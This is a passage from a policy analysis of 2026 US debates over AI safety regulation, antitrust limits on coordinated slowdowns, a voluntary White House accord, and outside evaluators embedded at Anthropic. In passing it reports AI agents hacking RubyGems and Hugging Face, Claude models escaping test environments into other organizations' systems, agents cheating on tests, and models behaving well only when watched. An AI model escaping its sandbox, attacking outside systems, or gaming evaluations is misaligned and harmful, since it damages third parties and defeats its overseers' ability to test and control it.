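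The penalties are large enough to worry the companies' lawyers. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so the companies could owe $1.5 billion for a delay that cost customers $500 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

A public offer to a rival can lead to an antitrust charge even before anyone accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, over remarks on an earnings call that the agency considered an invitation to the company's rival to end a price war. Amodei addressed much of his essay to governments, and the law generally protects requests to the government. A chief executive who publicly promised to slow down by a set amount if a named rival did too would run a greater legal risk.

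Amodei prefers capability checkpoints, which would limit output only when a model reached them. They are easier to defend than a fixed delay, but still legally risky if the companies bind one another. Felstead discusses a compromise in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers any pause. He considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, but if one company's failed test stops another company's work, the contracts together still function like a joint restraint. He also points out that the firm commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold also make it easier to prove in court that an agreement exists.

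### The Banks and Schiff bill

Amodei wanted the waiver to cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations." U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had already introduced a broader bill on July 23. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect agreements to delay AI as well as conversations about it.

The exemption would cover six kinds of risk:

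- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or helps AI to do so, in a way that creates one of the risks above;
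- weak protection against unauthorized access that could lead to any of these or benefit one of those countries.

Companies could share information and help each other with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. A 60-day wait like the one above could qualify under the fifth category.

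If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other aim. That would be hard to prove, because a slowdown would also save the companies money on chips and might protect the leader's position. Plaintiffs could also cite Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage" as evidence against the companies.

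Other parts of the bill are looser. The companies would not need the Justice Department's approval, or even have to wait for a reply. By comparison, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and then wait 30 days. The notices would also stay secret, so a small competitor or a customer might never learn that the companies had agreed to a delay.

The sponsors say the bill leaves protections against price-fixing intact, according to Mills. Its explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to the section on exchanging information, not to the section on delays. An agreement to fix prices would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but an agreement to "limit use" could look a lot like a boycott of certain customers. Congress could easily extend the ban to the section on delays.

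The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement, even one made in good faith, if it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. An administration opposed to pacing could use this power by arguing that an American delay would let Chinese companies catch up.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had offered an earlier version of the exemption in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, and he introduced a companion bill in the House with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House bill. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to WTFVote's *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026), and does not appear to have moved since. If it does not pass before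 this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even if it passed, it would not bind Europe, where all these companies sell their products. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, wrote that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver like Amodei's. This is a slight exaggeration, because the European Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but since 2004 companies in the European Union have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal.

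### Whether the companies need an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case for the bill. Its authors' organization, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors on the text, so the article is hardly neutral, but the problem it describes is believable. A researcher who finds a flaw that may affect a rival's model wants to call a counterpart there the same day. Lawyers at the researcher's company cannot quickly tell whether the call is legal, so the safe advice is not to make it.

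The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. He said the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to 4 to 6 months, partly because of distillation. If that is right, fear of antitrust suits may be reducing the lead that Amodei wanted to use for safety.

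It is hard to tell how much of the silence is due to antitrust law. Much of the evidence comes from the companies and their lawyers, who would benefit from an exemption, and the Just Security article concedes that competition and personal rivalries also get in the way. The companies have also cooperated to some extent. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* says Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would not comment on that case but said he was open to "creative solutions".

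In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the exemption and call the companies' request for one a "ruse." They propose giving the safety talks a proper structure instead, as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington."

Many competition lawyers also distrust an exemption, though not necessarily the companies' motives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, asked a politically mixed group of antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate a slowdown need special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One recalled the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", which fairly describes the steel conduit case. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can amend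 or withdraw guidance much more easily.

Existing law offers some ways to structure such talks. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standard-setting organization, and several favored a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket argues that these letters could also stop a security coalition from turning into a cartel, because the companies must first disclose the plan to the government. The experts recognized weaknesses in this approach, with one asking for "prompt (!)" replies and another wishing for more confidence in today's agencies.

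Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and threat information, because those agreements are likely to be legal already and the companies mainly need reassurance. Cybersecurity offers a precedent for both guidance and legislation. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The Just Security article takes this as evidence that guidance will fall short again, because it does not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law.

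Their argument is stronger for joint delays, because a letter from the Justice Department would leave companies exposed to treble damages. But an exemption for delays would also be the easiest to abuse, and the Banks and Schiff bill would let companies start a secret delay without anyone's approval. Requiring approval and publishing at least a summary of each agreement would address much of this concern.

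Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring companies to stop development when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so they would hardly need an exemption. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance to any special treatment for agreements. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

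## How legislators answered: the objection to self-regulation

Only Congress could bind every American AI company, and its members began reacting within a day of Amodei's essay. They also had other news to react to. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had just said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", and Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at the company, had put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%, according to *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026). On September 11 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Many legislators who spoke that week were therefore talking about AI companies in general, and some probably had not read Amodei's proposal.

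In a three-sentence Substack note on September 14, Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, called for holding AI companies accountable for the safety of their products (Warnock, 2026). He wrote, "We cannot rely on them to regulate themselves", and said Congress must act now. He did not name Anthropic or Amodei.

### Positions in the first week

The table draws mainly on Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

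| Legislator | Date | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson, Republican, Speaker of the House | September 13 and 15 | Companies can "self-police" and slow down if they want to; no moratorium | The call to slow down |
| Raphael Warnock, Democrat, Georgia | September 14 | Congress must act because companies will not regulate themselves reliably | AI companies in general |
| Josh Hawley, Republican, Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat, Connecticut | September 15 | Congress should vote on their bill for compulsory government testing | Rogue agents and industry-led testing |
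| John Thune, Republican, Senate majority leader | September 15 | His bill with Amy Klobuchar is the "right approach", but it may not get any traction | AI legislation in general |
| John Barrasso, Republican, majority whip | September 15 | No solution is close to a vote | AI legislation in general |
| Maria Cantwell, Democrat, Washington | September 15 | Strong federal standards and independent testing; no weak federal law that overrides the states | The AI industry in general |
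| Thom Tillis, Republican, North Carolina | September 15 | Industry should first work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then write some of that into law | The AI industry in general |
| Brett Guthrie, Republican, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee | September 16 | Limiting America and expecting China to follow is "extremely naive" | The idea of slowing down |

Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, responded to Amodei more directly than any of the others. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

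Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to go much further than Amodei. They had already called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a pause in advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Their bill, unveiled on September 23, would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar stressed that he wanted to pause only "the most dangerous kind of research and development", not all AI.

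Other Democrats proposed more ordinary measures. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan Senate committee on AI with subpoena power, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Ted Lieu of California, working with Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

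Some state legislators had asked companies to slow down voluntarily before Amodei did. On September 3, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, cited reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies. The group included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. These legislators had spent years passing binding laws and evidently saw no contradiction in also asking companies to act voluntarily.

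### The bills in the Senate

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year earlier. In a letter to congressional leaders, they argued that the recent attacks had removed any doubt about what rogue agents could do. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience handling dangerous secrets. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Those who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas California's fine is capped at $1 million per violation. The requirement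 would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The word "approval" in Nextgov's headline overstates what the bill requires. The bill sets no passing grade, and a developer complies by joining the program and supplying what officials request. Government experts would take over the testing. If they found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would write a formal report and recommend safeguards, but the company would not have to follow the recommendations and would still decide whether to release the model. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, so the bill is mainly a way to collect evidence for a binding standard later.

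Thune's bill had a better chance of reaching a vote because he, as majority leader, largely controls what the Senate votes on. He was working on it with Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

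The negotiators had not published a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others. AI developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The law would also override state AI laws.

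These terms are tougher in one respect than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, but the negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. A power to block dangerous models is of little use if officials know only what the companies choose to test. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, a scope that might exclude the kind of loss of control that had just happened at OpenAI.

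OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the negotiations might let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic thus raised this objection to a Senate bill on the same day that Warnock raised it about AI companies. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election.

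### Companies should not set the rules

A company that writes its own safety standard chooses the test and the passing grade, and it knows roughly how its model will score. Even honest staff who have worked on a model for a year will find reasons to think it is safe, especially when each week of delay costs a great deal of money.

Tillis's plan could carry the same problem into law. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then codify some of the results. Legislators would be starting from rules that the companies had written. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

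Amodei could fairly reply that he agreed with Warnock. He had told senators in 2023 that private action was not enough, and in June 2026 he had asked for a regulator that could block releases. In late November he warned that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He wanted voluntary standards alongside a law partly because he expected Congress to be slow, and nothing that happened in September contradicted that expectation.

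His reply is weaker on who writes the standard. Twenty organizations and five individuals sent a letter about this to Thune, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate on September 16. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and joined the state legislators' appeal two weeks earlier, also signed.

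They called their demands the minimum for any federal law on frontier AI. Anthropic's June legislative proposal met some of these demands more fully than others.

| Subject | What the coalition demanded | What Anthropic had proposed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The government, not AI companies, sets mandatory and enforceable standards | Each company writes its own safety framework and must follow it; an agency might act if the company or its evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe |
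| Evaluation | Mandatory, independent audits, with more examination of models before companies deploy them | Mandatory review by an independent evaluator, which the company chooses |
| State laws | Federal rules are a floor, and states can add stricter ones | Congress overrides state laws only where its own law is at least as strong as Anthropic's framework |

The coalition also mentioned whistleblower protections and rules on children's use of chatbots, but did not make its support depend on them.

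The coalition's main demand conflicts with Anthropic's framework. The coalition did not ask Congress to write particular tests into a statute, so a regulator could set the standards and revise them every few months. That would address most of Amodei's concern, which he had raised before and could raise again, that official standards for AI go out of date within months.

The signatories argued that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding standards. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following their own safety commitments. They added that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Wall Street Journal reported the RubyGems attack about four months after it happened, which supports the complaint about openness.

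More openness would not fully solve the problem either, because a company can disclose a danger and still go ahead. Under a binding standard, a regulator could use the same disclosure to stop the company.

The coalition did not name Anthropic or Amodei. It called the companies' recent voluntary commitments to transparency "a step forward", which presumably covered Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to let in outside evaluators. But it objected to any law that went no further than these commitments.

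### Existing law is enough

Trump wrote on September 14 that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Two days later, David Sacks said that existing rules held AI companies responsible for harmful tools, according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Wimbish and Dayen, writing for the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, also favored using existing laws over panicking, though their politics are far from the White House's.

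There is a good case for this view. Breaking into another company's computers is already a crime, and a company that suffers an attack can sue for negligence. The government can move fast when it wants to, as it did in June, when a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Courts and agencies can apply existing laws now, while a new statute might take years.

However, the main federal hacking law was written for people and generally requires an intentional break-in. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned against concluding that nobody is responsible when an agent causes damage, because then "everyone's agent is attacking everyone else's." Hawley evidently saw a gap too. At a September 30 hearing, he promoted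 an upcoming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Lawsuits also give companies too little reason to prevent a very large disaster. Suppose a company worth $5 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, one-hundredth of the expected damage. This is a strong argument for the preventive rules Amodei wanted. Liability works much better for smaller and more frequent harms.

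The June order also reflects poorly on existing powers. In August, senators asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, and gave it 30 days to answer (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A power may stop a particular release, but it gives companies no standard to design for if neither they nor senators can predict when the government will use it.

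### Regulation would help China

Johnson said on September 15 that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium. Guthrie mocked the idea that China would see American restraint as "very altruistic" and copy it. Trump wrote that Chinese president Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

The argument is serious because the American lead may be short. Chris Meserole had put it at as little as four months. If American companies had to wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next, as Amodei wanted, and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would lose a four-month lead in two generations of models.

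That argument is much less persuasive against safety testing. A company can keep training its next model while testers examine the finished one, so a 30-day test before release delays customers' access by a month without necessarily delaying research. Johnson conflated safety testing with a moratorium. He was rejecting a moratorium, which Sanders and Casar wanted and Amodei did not.

Amodei's plan included chip controls and verification because he did not expect China to act out of altruism either. According to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, likewise argued that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the race. Senator Schiff's office made a commercial argument in its August letter, saying that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted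 American models. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but a customer who mainly wants a cheap model may not care.

China has been stricter than Trump suggested. In 2023 it began requiring many public chatbots to undergo a government security assessment, largely to control political content. Those rules have not made Chinese models safe in Amodei's sense, but they show that a country can require checks before release and stay close to the frontier.

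### The warnings serve the companies' finances

Wimbish and Dayen suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down because they were spending so much money. Each company has to keep buying chips while its rivals do, but if they all agreed to slow down, they could all spend less without falling behind. Wimbish and Dayen were among the few critics that week to address the coordination in Amodei's essay, and they called the companies' reported plan for a joint standards body "cartelization".

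Trump made nearly the opposite argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Companies have often asked for regulation they expected to survive. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to challenge the leading brand. But the law also banned most flavored cigarettes and made companies disclose their ingredients to the government, so Philip Morris's motives are little guide to whether it was a good law.

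The same is true of pacing, since an agreement that makes a race less dangerous also makes it less expensive. The companies could be sincere about safety and still save money. Amodei could point out that he had asked for mandatory testing in 2023, long before Anthropic reached its present size. Anthropic was also open about its commercial interest. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said on September 16 that it was good for businesses to know the rules of the road.

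The suspicion that companies want to save money is most useful for judging the terms of an agreement. A company with mainly that motive would want a private agreement to slow down, with no outside checks or published text. It would be less likely to want evaluators who can publish criticism or a regulator that can block its best model. Amodei asked for these checks as well as the agreement, so saving money does not explain his whole proposal. It would be a much better explanation of the outcome if Congress allowed the companies to coordinate but never passed the rest.

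Amodei had also told CBS that "the government and the public need to have a stake" in AI, which Wimbish and Dayen read as a request for taxpayers' money. He may have meant only that the public should have a say.

### Trump, Sacks and the chances of a law

Trump was the first to dismiss the warnings. On September 13, in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

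Sacks had left his post as AI czar but chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. After daring the companies to slow down on their own, he too used the word "hoax" on September 16, referring to the claim that AI would soon end civilization. Vice President JD Vance objected to a "one-world governance structure" and said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop or build a defense against it.

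Sacks answered Amodei's proposal with a dare but ignored Amodei's reason for wanting everyone to slow down together. The word "hoax" was a weak answer. Trump and Sacks mostly attacked Coxon's warning of extinction rather than Amodei's near-term prediction about agents taking over the internet.

Their dismissals made a law much less likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which in September 2026 meant that at least 13 Republicans would have to join all 47 Democrats and independents. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 Senate votes, including at least 20 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. Basu thought a consensus on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026, and probably until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress.

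Trump's opposition also affected what reached a vote. Johnson had said he would call the House back if "we had the solution", but he largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He planned no action before a six-week recess lasting until after the election. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15.

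Trump was not the only obstacle, since Congress had passed no AI safety law under President Joe Biden either. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but little came of it. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not managed to pass a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner thought Congress never acted without a "holy heck moment".

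The White House's position left more room for voluntary standards than for a law. In July, Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) had called Hassabis's plan politically astute for this reason. The administration had repeatedly said it did not want to license AI, but Trump might accept a body that companies funded and joined voluntarily. Johnson and Sacks were now telling the companies to act on their own, which Warnock and the coalition did not trust them to do. On September 15, Johnson said that he and Trump were "summoning" the heads of the AI companies to the White House, possibly within the week.

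## September and October 2026: the voluntary accord, outside evaluators and the blocked bill

On September 29, 2026, two weeks after Speaker Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning the heads of the AI companies, leaders of six technology companies met Trump at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about safety controls. On the same day, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have created a federal AI Safety Board. Amodei had wanted governments to write binding rules while companies agreed on standards, but only the companies had reached an agreement by that evening.

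### What the companies promised

The accord's name comes from an executive order Trump signed that day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Despite its name, the accord applies to the frontier models that companies were already training and selling.

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Four of these companies had also signed the White House commitments of July 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed those commitments but not the accord.

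webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises to have:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
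- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The structure is sensible, and banks and other large companies manage financial risk in much the same way. The promise about hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

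The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The board committee might help with this problem, since executives would find it harder to withhold warnings from a committee that hears directly from safety staff. But having a committee is not enough, since OpenAI had already set up a board committee on safety in 2024.

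The accord's weakest wording is "operating as intended". The outside evaluator has to assess whether a company's controls do what the company meant them to do, but the accord sets no minimum for what they must achieve. If a company designs a filter to block 60% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and it does, the evaluator could honestly report that the filter works as intended, even though the other 40% get through.

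The accord also doesn't commit anyone to slow down, wait between models or stop at a capability checkpoint, which probably explains why Zuckerberg could sign it after warning that the United States might lose its lead with even a month's delay. The part closest to Amodei's common safety standards is a promise to meet regularly and work out updated standards and best practices as models improve. The companies had not yet written any common standards. They would also have to be careful at these meetings, because Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

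### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. The comparison is poor, because courts can enforce a constitution against a government, while no court or agency can enforce the accord itself. The accord sets no deadline or penalty, and the signatories did not name anyone to decide whether a company had kept its commitments.

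If Google, for example, never hired an outside evaluator, the other signatories could complain and Trump could criticize the company on social media, but breaking the promise would not in itself be illegal.

The Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that lied about its controls. Investors can also sue if a prospectus contains a materially false statement, which mattered to Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares. A company that copied the accord's promises into its safety plan under SB 53 would give them legal force in California. These laws would do little about a company that kept weak controls and described them truthfully.

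A company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has good commercial reasons to keep a public promise. The Newsweek commentary summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026) was therefore a little too cynical in calling morality perhaps the last word one might associate with corporate boardrooms. But a breach hurts a company's reputation only if outsiders find out about it, and the companies did not promise to publish their evaluators' reports, which go to the board.

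The government followed up on October 4, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. A task force can monitor the companies, but it can't fine them for breaking voluntary promises.

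### The AI Safety Board bill

The bill Cruz blocked would have set up an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Its supporters had presumably asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can stop by objecting.

In the same month, METR (2026), the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, with access to the model for 10 business days. It ran a few tests of its own, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The board would have had 45 days, or about 32 business days, which is roughly three times as long.

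The accord and the bill differ most in who can insist on an examination.

| | White House accord | AI Safety Board bill |
|---|---|---|
| Force | A promise | A federal law |
| Companies covered | Six that chose to sign | Every company within the law's definition, willing or not |
| Outside examiner | An auditor or evaluator that the company takes on as a partner | A board created by Congress |
| Timing | Controls operate during training and deployment; no date for the outside assessment | Access 45 days before release |
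| Changing the terms | The companies can update their standards whenever they meet | Congress has to pass an amendment |

The bill has much more force than the accord because companies would have to show their models to the board. The accord's timing is better in one respect, since its controls are supposed to operate during training. A board that first saw a model 45 days before release could be too late to prevent an escape like the one in July. A good law would keep the accord's scope and make compliance mandatory, as the bill does.

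Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), and thought a federal standard had to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws." His complaint about state laws probably matters more. In 2025 he had tried to negotiate a five-year ban on them, and the bill he was discussing with Thune and Klobuchar would have overridden them. A board with early access to models would not by itself change state laws, and if Cruz let it through, he would have less to trade for preemption.

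### Whether the accord weakened the case for a law

Some people at the White House treated the accord as a substitute for regulation. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu judged that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent safety failures.

Even so, the accord is unlikely to have caused the bill's defeat that day, because the bill already faced other obstacles. On September 14, Trump had dismissed the need for new rules. John Barrasso, the majority whip, had said the next day that no solution was close to a vote, and the talks on Thune's bill had stalled by the time the companies signed. Cruz's complaint about state laws was more than a year old.

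The timing does not fully settle the matter. Johnson had announced the meeting on September 15, so senators had two weeks to expect some kind of voluntary deal, which may have made them more comfortable doing nothing. A senator who had supported a bill and then dropped it because of the accord would be better evidence. Trump, Sacks and Cruz had not changed their minds.

The accord could also help a future law. The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord gives Thom Tillis, who had wanted Congress to build on the industry's own rules, a starting point. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said it was not "the only thing that we will ever do", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

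For now, the accord and the blocked bill both seem to have come about because Republican leaders preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. The accord gave those leaders a better answer to anyone who asked what they were doing about AI safety. Whether it also reduces the number of votes for a bill won't be clear until Congress next considers one.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic was already doing more than the accord asked. In his September essay, Amodei had committed the company to embedded evaluators. He wanted them to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well models are aligned. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product.

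On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, who received company equipment and a place to work. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

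This is a big change from ten business days with a model and a questionnaire. An evaluator with only a questionnaire learns about the subjects it covers and has to trust the answers. Someone with an employee's access can look for records that nobody thought to mention. If Anthropic reported testing a safeguard before a release, for example, the METR team might be able to look up when the test took place.

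Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the evidence to outside evaluators, who would publish their conclusions. Anthropic chose the evaluators itself. Besides METR, it was working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have an unusually strong interest in doing the job well because it was the victim of July's attack.

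The company also expects evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and in how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only in response to signs that it is being watched. It says they should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR seems to meet the financial part of this. It assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Accenture is a more awkward choice because it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It announced a large business partnership with the company in December 2025 and helps its own clients adopt Claude.

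Access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. The six evaluators now see material that Anthropic keeps from nearly everyone outside the company, so a thief might find METR an easier target than Anthropic. For this reason, Anthropic's June proposal to Congress had included a security requirement for evaluators.

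### What METR may publish, and what it has published

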